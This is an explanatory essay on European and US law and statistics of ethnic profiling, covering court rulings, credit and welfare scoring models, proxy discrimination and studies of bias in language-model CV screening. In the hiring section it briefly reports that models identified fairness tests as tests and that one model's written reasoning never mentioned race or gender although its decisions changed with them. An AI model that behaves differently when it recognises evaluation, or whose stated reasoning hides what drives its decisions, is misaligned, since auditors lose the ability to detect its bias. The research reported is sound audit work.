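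### The "but for" test

Following a test from the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, the judges considered whether the police would have treated a person the same way if the person's ethnicity had been different and everything else the same. On the State's own account of its example, two white men at the rest stop would probably have been left alone.

The court then drew a general conclusion from the State's claim that officers used ethnicity only when necessary. Officers need to consider ethnicity only if doing so changes whom they stop. So when they do need it, they stop some people they would otherwise have let pass, even if the decision to stop them also depends on other indicators.

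Suppose a profile gives passengers points for their route, luggage and behaviour, adds 10 points for a matching ethnic appearance, and flags anyone with at least 60. A passenger with 55 points from the other indicators is flagged only if he has the matching appearance, so ethnicity determines the outcome even though it supplies just 10 of his 65 points.

A passenger with 65 points from the other indicators would be flagged whatever their ethnicity, so the court went too far in saying that ethnicity is decisive whenever officers use it. But the claimants wanted a ban on future conduct, which required them to show only a realistic risk that ethnicity would decide some cases. The State's defence had more or less conceded this risk.

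The court's next step is more doubtful. Under the European case law, a government can never justify a difference in treatment based "exclusively or to a decisive extent" on ethnicity. For other differences based on ethnicity, it must show "very weighty reasons". The judges held that the stops were based on ethnicity to a decisive extent, because ethnicity determined who was stopped, and so could not be justified. Yet they had said earlier that a decision can fail the "but for" test without being based on ethnicity to a decisive extent. If every decision that fails the test is based on ethnicity to a decisive extent, the "very weighty reasons" standard would never apply.

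### The missing figures

The outcome did not depend on that step, because the court also applied the "very weighty reasons" standard and found that the State had not met it. The State had argued only that ethnic features can, but do not necessarily, indicate someone's nationality or origin. It gave no scientific evidence and no figures on how often they do.

The State also said that a pilot study, which it did not submit, showed the checks would become completely ineffective if officers stopped using intelligence. The judges answered that nobody had asked the police to give up intelligence. The State had to show that officers needed ethnicity in addition to everything else they knew.

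Suppose 20 passengers on a flight match a profile in every respect except ethnicity. Five of them are Black, and two of those five are in the country illegally. None of the other 15 are. Officers with time for five checks would find both people by checking the Black passengers, but would find only 0.5 on average by choosing five passengers at random. With time for 20 checks, they could check everyone and find both without using ethnicity. Whether ethnicity is necessary therefore depends on the size of each group, how many of its members are in the country illegally, and how many checks the police can make.

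In this example, three of the five Black passengers are in the country legally, yet appearance still helps to find the two who are not. So the court had weaker support for its conclusion that ethnicity is unsuitable as an indicator of nationality. The police would have to measure whether appearance helps on a particular route, and their records would be unreliable evidence. As Amnesty International pointed out, officers looking for people who "look Nigerian" will overlook Nigerians of Chinese descent, who will then be missing from the statistics.

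### The lower court's reasoning

In 2021, the District Court of The Hague ruled for the State. It accepted that appearance could sometimes be an objective indication of origin. The court thought ethnicity might occasionally tip the balance without being the only or most decisive factor. Checking every passenger on a flight would amount to a border control, which Schengen rules forbid. The claimants had not disputed that random checks would be much less effective.

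On the evidence, the appeal court's decision was better than the district court's. The district court had a point that weight matters, since a profile that adds 10 points for ethnicity changes fewer decisions than one that adds 50, and the court's reading still gives the "very weighty reasons" standard some role. But the passenger with 55 points is stopped because of his ethnicity under either profile. The comparison with random checks was also wrong, because officers who ignored ethnicity could still use routes, behaviour and intelligence.

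The ban covers every selection decision in these checks based wholly or partly on race, a term the court used to include ethnicity. The judges left open whether officers could consider ethnicity to help someone at risk of human trafficking. They relied on a protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights that some European countries have not ratified, so a similar case in one of those countries might need a different legal basis.

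### Electricity meters in a Roma district

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 is the main European law on ethnicity for lenders, employers and benefits agencies. It covers work, social protection, housing and the supply of goods and services. It forbids direct discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions for genuine occupational requirements and for measures that compensate for disadvantage. There is no exception for accurate statistics, so a bank that scored applicants lower for being Roma would break the law even if Roma customers defaulted more often.

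The leading case is about electricity meters in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000, the supplier put meters 1.7 metres above the ground in other districts, but on pylons at six to seven metres in a mostly Roma district. The company said that people there had been tampering with meters and connecting themselves to the network illegally. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, complained that she could not read her meter and thought she was being overcharged.

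In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the directive protected Nikolova, who was not Roma, because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbours. The same reasoning would help a person whom a model wrongly classified as Roma because of a surname.

The court held that the policy was direct discrimination if the residents' ethnic origin had determined the company's decision. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether it had, but listed evidence to consider. The company had raised meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and in other cases it had said that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering. When asked to prove the tampering, the company had replied that the problem was common knowledge. If such facts suggested discrimination, the company would have to prove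 that ethnicity had played no part.

Even if the company proved this, the policy could still be indirect discrimination. The court accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that raising the meters probably worked. But it told the Bulgarian court to consider that most residents had done nothing wrong and "cannot be held accountable for such acts caused by third parties". If 100 of a district's 500 households tamper with their meters, the other 400 have their meters on pylons because of what their neighbours did.

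The judges thought the policy was probably disproportionate, but they emphasised that it was compulsory, long-lasting and stigmatising. An extra letter asking for proof of income is a much smaller burden, so the ruling does not make every district-based score unlawful. The Bulgarian court never gave a final ruling because, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*, the company agreed to move the meters first.

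### The nationality exclusion

The Race Equality Directive explicitly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality and does not affect countries' rules on entry and residence. A company that gives every non-citizen a lower score is therefore not directly discriminating by ethnic origin under the directive, unless it is using citizenship as a pretext for scoring by ethnicity.

The Court of Justice has also read "ethnic origin" narrowly. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender demanded a passport or residence permit as extra proof of identity from a Danish citizen born in Bosnia, because his driving licence showed that he was born outside the EU and its close trading partners. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination, because a country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin and a country can have several ethnic groups. Both points are true, but they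 are an odd reason to treat country of birth in a risk score as unrelated to ethnicity, since it can be strong evidence of ethnicity without establishing it.

Other rules give some protection against nationality discrimination. EU citizens are protected in matters that the EU treaties cover. A Spanish nurse working in Utrecht can rely on this protection, while a Filipino colleague generally cannot. In *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a Turkish worker who was refused emergency unemployment assistance. It held that a government needs very weighty reasons to treat people differently solely because of nationality. States have more freedom when they decide who may enter.

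National laws can also go further. In a Finnish case described by the European e-Justice Portal, a bank refused to accept an Estonian passport as proof of identity for online banking, arguing that foreign customers posed a greater risk of money laundering. The national equality board found indirect discrimination, even though the bank's demand was much like the Danish lender's.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids consumer lenders from setting loan conditions that discriminate against legal residents by nationality or place of residence. Conditions may still differ where objective criteria justify the difference. A residence permit that expires before the last repayment might qualify, but a high default rate among people of the same nationality looks much harder to defend.

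### A Finnish credit score

In July 2015, a man in his thirties from rural Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused his application. He had no record of missed payments, and the company had not asked about his income. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the scoring system gave him points for his age, gender, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how common bad credit records were among people who shared each trait. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than the country's Swedish-speaking minority. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

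Svea Ekonomi had so little information about the individual that its score depended almost entirely on group averages, as in Phelps's formula. On 21 March 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and threatened a fine of €100,000 if the company continued. *Algorithms in credit scoring*, published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination on several grounds at once. According to Equinet, the company had defended the scoring as economically justified, and the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said that other lenders appeared to use similar methods. Svea Ekonomi announced an appeal but never made one.

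The tribunal did not have to decide whether Finnish speakers are an ethnic group, because it could treat language as a separate ground of discrimination. It also said that a person's ability to repay cannot be deduced from where they live, even by statistical methods. This is correct if it means that a postcode cannot prove whether a particular person will repay, but default rates can differ between districts, and a lender can measure the difference.

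AlgorithmWatch reads the decision as still allowing a lender to calculate a score from group data, but not to refuse credit on that basis alone. That would be more permissive than the Hague judgment. Suppose Svea Ekonomi had checked the man's income and he had then missed the threshold by two points because he spoke Finnish. The lender would no longer have relied only on group data, but under the "but for" test it would still have refused him because of his language.

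Finland's data protection authority separately ordered the company to explain to the applicant how its automated system reached decisions, according to the European Data Protection Board's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. Without this explanation, an applicant may never learn that a score used his mother tongue.

### Ethnicity and nationality in data protection law

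The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lists racial or ethnic origin, religion and health among its "special categories" of personal data. Nationality is not on the list. Organisations may not process special-category data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further and excludes this data from assessments of whether a consumer can repay.

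An organisation that uses nationality still has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, such as processing data fairly and collecting no more than it needs. A regulator can fine an organisation for using nationality in a discriminatory way, as happened in the Dutch childcare benefits case.

Data that indirectly reveal a listed trait can also count as special-category data. The Court of Justice held in 2022, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that publishing a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation and so needed the stricter protection. By the same logic, the linked records behind Denmark's Model Abroad could count as data on ethnic origin, though courts have not settled how strong the inference must be.

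### The AI Act and tests for bias

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they score consumers' creditworthiness, select job applicants or help public authorities decide whether to grant or reclaim benefits. The rules for these systems do not specifically ban ethnicity as an input, but they require developers to examine their data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The Act separately bans software that uses biometric data, such as photographs of people's faces, to sort individuals by race.

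The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules for credit scoring, hiring and benefits now start on 2 December 2027. The Race Equality Directive and the GDPR already apply, so the delay does not make any discriminatory score lawful. But rejected applicants may find discrimination harder to prove until the new rules start, because developers do not yet have to produce the documentation that could reveal it.

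The same amendments made it easier to use ethnic data to test for bias, as researchers did in the audit of the US lender. The original AI Act permitted this only for developers of high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to developers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI, and gave the example of biased tools for assessing applications for public permits. The permission already applies, so developers can test their systems before the high-risk rules start.

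A company may process ethnic data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, which reproduces the new rule. It must restrict access, keep the data from other parties and record why it needed them. It must also delete them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends. The European Commission had proposed to let companies use such data where "necessary", but the legislators restored "strictly necessary", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection bodies had recommended this in January, the National Law Review reports. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR itself was still in the legislative process in July, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

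Article 4a is unlikely to let a lender give its model ethnicity as an input to correct bias, even though doing so corrected the miscalibration in the US audit. Such a model needs every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the lender uses it, whereas the article requires the lender to delete the data once it has corrected the bias. The article also creates an exception only to data protection law, so a lender that charged a Roma applicant more because of the correction would still be discriminating directly under the Race Equality Directive. The lender could instead use the test to look for what its files are missing, such as rent payments or income earned abroad, and add that information for all applicants.

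## Can a model profile by ethnicity without being given it?

A lender that leaves ethnicity out of its model, as US and European law require, may still score people partly by ethnicity. If default rates differ between ethnic groups and the groups tend to live in different places, postcode will predict default, and the model will give postcode some of the weight it would have given ethnicity.

### How postcode takes on the weight of ethnicity

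Suppose Groups A and B each have 1,000 borrowers, with default rates of 10% and 5%. North district has 800 borrowers from Group A and 200 from Group B, and the rest live in South district. Within each group, the default rate is the same in both districts, so living in North does not itself make anyone more likely to default.

A regression is a formula that adds up a weight for each input. If the lender includes both ethnicity and district, it gets:

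risk = 5% + 5 points if in Group A + 0 points if in North

Without ethnicity, the lender can only compare the districts. In North, 80 borrowers from Group A and 10 from Group B default, which is 9% of residents. In South, the numbers are 20 and 40, or 6%. The blind regression is therefore:

risk = 6% + 3 points if in North

All three points come from ethnicity. A member of Group B who lives in North has a true risk of 5% but gets a score of 9%, because most of the neighbours belong to Group A. In a simple regression like this one, the size of the effect follows a formula:

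weight in blind model = input's own effect + effect of ethnicity × difference in Group A's share

The last term is Group A's share of the people who have the input minus its share of those who do not. Group A makes up 80% of North and 20% of South, so the weight on district is 0 + 5 × 0.6 = 3 points.

Other inputs correlate with ethnicity but also predict default within each ethnic group. Suppose large debts add 5 points to the risk of default in either group, and that 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B have them. If the base rates are still 10% and 5%, belonging to Group A adds another 4 points. A blind model that uses only debt will give it a weight of 5 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.8 points, of which only 0.8 come from ethnicity.

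Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy as something in the model that correlates closely with a protected characteristic and influences the result. District clearly fits this definition, and debt fits it to some degree. A lender that deleted every input correlated with ethnicity would also delete debt, although most of debt's weight has nothing to do with ethnicity.

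### The Pope and Sydnor correction

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to remove the 0.8 points and keep the other 5. The developer first trains the model with ethnicity as an input, so that the weight on debt reflects only debt's own predictive value. The model then scores every applicant using the average value of ethnicity. Half the borrowers in the example belong to Group A, so every applicant gets half of the 4 points.

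The table shows the results for two separate models, one that uses district and one that uses debt.

| | True risk, Group A | True risk, Group B | Blind score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in North | 10% | 5% | 9% | 7.5% |
| Lives in South | 10% | 5% | 6% | 7.5% |
| Large debts | 12% | 8% | 10.4% | 10% |
| Small debts | 7% | 3% | 4.6% | 5% |

After the correction, district does not affect the score and large debts add exactly 5 points. In a more complicated model, where debt might matter more in one group than in the other, the developer can score each applicant once as a member of each group and average the results. Pope and Sydnor illustrate the method with data from a US programme for unemployed workers, and argue that it reduces accuracy less than banning contentious inputs.

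After the correction, Group A's average score is still 8%, compared with 7% for Group B, because more of Group A's members have large debts. These scores are not calibrated within each group, since the true rates are 10% and 5%. The blind model's averages of 8.1% and 6.9% are slightly closer to those rates, so the correction would probably worsen the underestimation of Black borrowers' risk in the US lending audit. The correction also can't repair outcome data that uneven checks have distorted.

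Removing proxy effects can still change many decisions. In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie tested two ways of doing this on New York City pretrial data. Both substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained before trial, compared with commonly used algorithms.

It is unclear whether US law allows developers to train a model this way. Yang and Dobbie argue that the corrected model treats people equally, because two people with the same file get the same score whatever their race. But the developer has to use race to set the weights, and some people end up worse off. In the example, everyone's score in South rises from 6% to 7.5%, and four-fifths of the people there belong to Group B. People in South could complain that they pay more interest because the lender took race into account.

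Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, expect courts to treat race-aware corrections as a form of affirmative action, which would put the corrections at serious legal risk. *Race-Aware Algorithms* objects that this view assumes removing a bias against Black people discriminates against white people. Regulation B may also be an obstacle for lenders, since its ban on considering race could cover training a model. Employers face a ban on altering test results by race. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) cites a 2006 case in which a court applied that ban to a city that had separated civil service exam scores by race and sex. The Pope and Sydnor method uses one formula for everyone, so a court might rule differently on it.

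Prince and Schwarcz, writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, suggest that lawmakers could require firms to use models that isolate the predictive power of permitted inputs. In the EU, the correction seems to fit Article 4a better than an aware model does, because the developer needs ethnicity only for the training data and could then delete it. Many lenders would have to infer ethnicity from names and addresses. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared leading methods and found that none is best for every purpose.

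### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Officials investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some only had to send in documents such as bank statements, but others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports obtained the model from the city, along with training data the city had disclosed by accident.

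The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. About 20 concerned language, such as which language a person spoke and whether they had passed the Dutch language requirement for welfare recipients. The journalists considered these the model's strongest proxies for ethnicity.

To measure the effect of language, they made two copies of the training data, giving everyone poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other. They changed as little else as possible in each person's file, ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10%. People were about 2.2 times as likely to exceed it with poor Dutch as with good Dutch.

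The journalists also compared people's actual files. Those who spoke a language besides Dutch were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.4, but Turkish speakers were under-represented.

The journalists then tested typical profiles, drawing on interviews with people the city had investigated. One was an Arabic-speaking man with poor Dutch who shared a home with three others in a district where nearly 70% of residents have a migrant background. When the journalists gave everyone in the data these characteristics, more than 16% scored above the cut-off. For a migrant mother, the figure was over 26%, more than five times as high as for a single Dutch man. Those two profiles differ in gender and family circumstances as well as language, so the comparison does not measure the effect of ethnicity alone.

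Lighthouse Reports did not have the results of the fraud investigations, so it could not check whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. As with the childcare benefit forms, they may have made more mistakes, which the city counted as fraud. Language would then predict the outcome both independently of ethnicity, like debt in the earlier example, and through it. The Pope and Sydnor method could separate the two effects, but the city would need to know each person's ethnicity to use it.

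The training data were also unrepresentative. About half the people in them had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample. Some cases came from anonymous tips or from checks on a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Part of the weight the model gave to language may therefore reflect whom the city chose to investigate.

The city's evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means cases found per check, the model would find about 32 cases per 100 people checked, compared with 21 for random checks. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model "essentially random guessing", though by the city's figure it performed better than that. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests found bias that the city could not remove. The city later concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy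 for migrant background, though it noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that officials could have found the problem before using the model, by examining its inputs and the history of Dutch welfare policy. They also describe a Dutch police model that forecasts where crime will occur. Police removed the share of residents with a non-Western background from its inputs before using it nationally in 2017, but the model still relied on past crime reports.

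### Changing the name on a CV

A language model that screens CVs can link ethnicity to job performance even if it has never seen the employer's records. It learns from a vast amount of text, and its developers then train it to behave as they want. Researchers test these models much as they test human recruiters, by submitting identical applications under different names. The results matter to companies such as Workday, which faces a US class action over its screening software.

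*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or white, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, had a "yes" rate 2.1 percentage points higher for white names. A field experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points.

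None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be due to chance, given the number of tests. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' additional training reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and their evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model. A gap in favour of Black applicants is also a legal problem, because Title VII protects white applicants as well.

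Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear gap between ethnic groups in the decisions of five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, using names that signalled white, Black, Hispanic or Asian identity. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they allowed for the number of tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points. The study used only 12 base profiles for each type of decision, so other applications might produce different results.

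### Why the results differ

The wording of the prompt can create a racial gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models on real CVs and told them not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no gap. When the researchers added Meta's name, location and culture to the prompt, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking the models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

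The gap persisted when the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description. They also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

Results also depend on how a CV signals ethnicity. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed names from 4,100 artificial Singaporean CVs and varied the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies listed. The 18 models tended to rank candidates with Chinese or Caucasian markers above those with Malay or Indian ones. When the models compared each CV with a version without these details, win rates for the best- and worst-treated groups differed by about 6.5 points on average.

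A model could identify a candidate's ethnicity from the stated languages alone. In a smaller test where only the language differed, the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models. The job adverts did not require Mandarin, but a model could still treat it as a useful skill, so ethnicity may not fully explain the preference.

*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) removed this complication by listing the same language on 620 artificial Australian CVs. Nine models still identified the intended ethnic group 76% of the time from details such as community work and interests, but ethnicity changed their suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

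Different signals of the same ethnicity can produce different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared signals such as names, dialect and explicit labels, and found that models' responses varied more with the type of signal than with the group being signalled.

Some apparent gaps come from the test's format. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between two CVs, the models usually picked the first. In one comparison, this format made minority candidates appear to succeed 39% as often as Anglo ones, but the gap disappeared when the researchers allowed ties. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any ethnic signal they measured.

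Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The models rarely gave that answer when the applications differed in quality, and the researchers found no clear ethnic gap in those cases either.

Karvonen and Marks located the pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white names in four open models, and set it to the midpoint between the two groups for every candidate. This resembles the Pope and Sydnor correction, which also gives everyone the same average value of ethnicity. Karvonen and Marks's intervention reduced racial gaps to below 2.5 points, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1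 and 3.7 points. The intervention requires access to a model's internal workings, which employers that use commercial models usually do not have.

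## When is a neutral score unlawful because of its effects?

An employer or lender can break US discrimination law without using ethnicity or intending any harm. In a disparate impact case, the court looks at whom a rule excludes and whether the organisation needs the rule. Disparate impact is often the only claim open to people who lose out because a score uses their postcode, language or schooling. Since 2025 the US federal government has been trying to end such claims.

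### The three steps

The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had confined Black employees at a North Carolina power station to its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in other departments. On the day in 1965 that Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high-school diploma, to work in any other department. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees hired earlier without a diploma were doing the same work well.

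The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power because the company had not shown that the diploma or the tests measured the ability to do the jobs. The Court did not require proof that the company meant to exclude Black workers.

Later cases turned this reasoning into a three-step test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The claimant must show that a specific practice causes a disparity between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity.

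The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas non-profit complained that a state agency gave too many tax credits for low-income housing to Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. By five votes to four, the Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but that claimants must prove causation and cannot rely on a gap in the figures alone. The non-profit later lost in the lower court because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the gap.

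Causation may be easier to prove for a risk score than for a housing agency's many separate decisions. A claimant with access to the model can rerun it with one input changed, as journalists did with language when they examined Rotterdam's welfare model. Title VII also lets claimants challenge a whole selection process if they cannot separate its parts, which helps when a model has hundreds of inputs.

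### The four-fifths rule

Suppose a lender approves 48% of applicants from Group A and 64% from Group B. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.75. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted for employment in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. To reach 0.8, the lender would have to approve 51.2% of Group A, or 32 more of every 1,000 Group A applicants.

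The four-fifths rule was always a rough guide for enforcement, and courts can find a disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 or reject a claim when it is below. Now that federal agencies have turned away from disparate impact cases, the ratio matters mainly to private claimants, states and companies that test their own models.

The ratio of approval rates does not show whether the lender treated equally risky applicants alike. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 10%, and its estimates are correct. If 48% of Group A and 64% of Group B fall below that limit, the ratio is 0.75 even though people with the same risk get the same decision. Now suppose 80% of Group A and 64% of Group B fall below the limit, but the lender approves 64% of each group. The ratio is 1, yet the lender has refused at least a fifth of the Group A applicants who fall below the limit.

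A low ratio can also be due to chance. With 25 applicants in each group, the lender in the first example would have approved 12 and 16 people, a difference that could easily be chance. If each group had 1,000 applicants, the same difference in approval rates would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

For fraud scores, the result of the four-fifths test depends on which outcome an auditor counts. If an agency flags 10% of Group A and 2% of Group B for investigation, then 90% and 98% are not flagged. The ratio of those two shares is 0.92, which passes the test even though members of Group A are five times as likely to be investigated.

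Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity. An employer might accept 20% of Group A and 40% of Group B for one job, and the reverse for another. If equal numbers from each group apply for each job, the overall ratio of selection rates is 1. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass an aggregate bias audit while systematically screening some applicants out.

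### Does a higher base rate justify the disparity?

A lender with a ratio of 0.75 may argue that Group A defaults more often. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists for *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how US lenders test for discrimination. One lawyer described an institution that reasons this way. It compares the default rates that a model predicts for Black and white borrowers with the rates in its historical records. If the two are in line, the institution believes it has a satisfactory business justification for the disparity.

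This is a rough check of calibration within each group. It would catch a model that overestimates Group A's risk, but the blind model in the US lending audit would pass easily because it predicted too few defaults among Black borrowers.

The check cannot show that the lender needs the inputs it uses. Suppose Group A has a default rate of 10% and Group B a rate of 5%. A model infers each applicant's group from surname and postcode, then scores everyone in Group A at 10% and everyone in Group B at 5%. Its predictions match the historical rates exactly, but it distinguishes between applicants only by ethnicity. A lender with a limit of 8% would refuse all of Group A, including the nine in ten who would repay.

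*Griggs* suggests a stricter standard, since the Court wanted selection tests to measure a person's fitness for the job. In the earlier regression examples, a lender can defend using debt because it predicts default within each group, even though large debts are more common in Group A. District is harder to defend because it makes no difference to risk within either group. A court would allow district if it accepted any correlation with default, but not if it required an input to reveal something about the applicant's own ability to repay.

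A group's higher base rate is a poor justification by itself for a score's unequal effects, but the facts behind that rate may be a good one. For example, a lender that can point to applicants' debts, income and missed payments does not need to cite the group's default rate.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Even a lender with a good justification can lose if another model would serve it as well with less disparity. Suppose the lender's current model approves 48% of Group A and 64% of Group B, and 4% of the approved borrowers default. An alternative approves 54% and 62%, with a default rate of 4.1%. The ratio of Group A's approval rate to Group B's rises from 0.75 to 0.87. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the lender would make 40 more loans and have about three more defaults. It is a matter of judgement whether the alternative serves the lender equally well, and regulators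 have never set a figure for how close the results must be.

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said they searched for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. The broader search is more likely to succeed, because removing an input such as debt may lose accuracy that a different combination of inputs would keep.

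Some modelling teams accept almost no loss of accuracy. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful. In the US lending audit, a change 2,000 times as large was well within the margin of error. Another participant noticed that lenders may let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Executives can also reject the fairer model and accept the legal risk.

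Lenders' fear of disparate treatment claims makes the search harder. Many withhold ethnicity data, and sometimes test results, from the people who build models. One engineer described developers who were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. One institution gives its modellers a tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it because repeated runs could indirectly reveal the demographic data. Many lenders also avoid methods that use ethnicity during training, such as the Pope and Sydnor correction.

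Participants mostly credited regulators' inspections, rather than private lawsuits, for lenders' testing. The lawyer whose institution relied on historical default rates said the institution would not review models at all without the legal risk. An engineer said lenders mostly test for disparities by race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that. A model could therefore disadvantage people from a particular country without anyone checking. Black and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts, so the interviews do not show how common each practice is.

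### The federal retreat

Federal pressure on lenders has since weakened. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate impact rules in Executive Order 14281, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026). The CFPB published its revision of Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and the changes took effect on 21 July. In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

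Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended lenders to face an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs*. The CFPB replaced this with a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act contains no such test. The rule still forbids proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them to discriminate. A lender could therefore use district because it predicted default, even if all the input's weight came from ethnicity. To show a violation, applicants would have to prove that the lender chose district to keep out Group A.

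The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, national origin and other traits. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the agency finds no language about effects in that phrase and objects that the old interpretation relied on legislative history. It also argues that disparate impact liability may push lenders to balance applicants by race, which could conflict with the Constitution.

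Employers and lenders worry that trying to avoid disparate impact can expose them to claims of disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down a new state rule in New Jersey, which it says forces lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

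Husch Blackwell reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed. On 27 May 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two firms that help lenders test their models sued the agency in Washington. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that Congress modelled the Act on *Griggs*, which a Senate committee cited in 1976, and that it rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. They also accuse the CFPB of failing to identify any concrete problem with the old rule and of allowing only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving.

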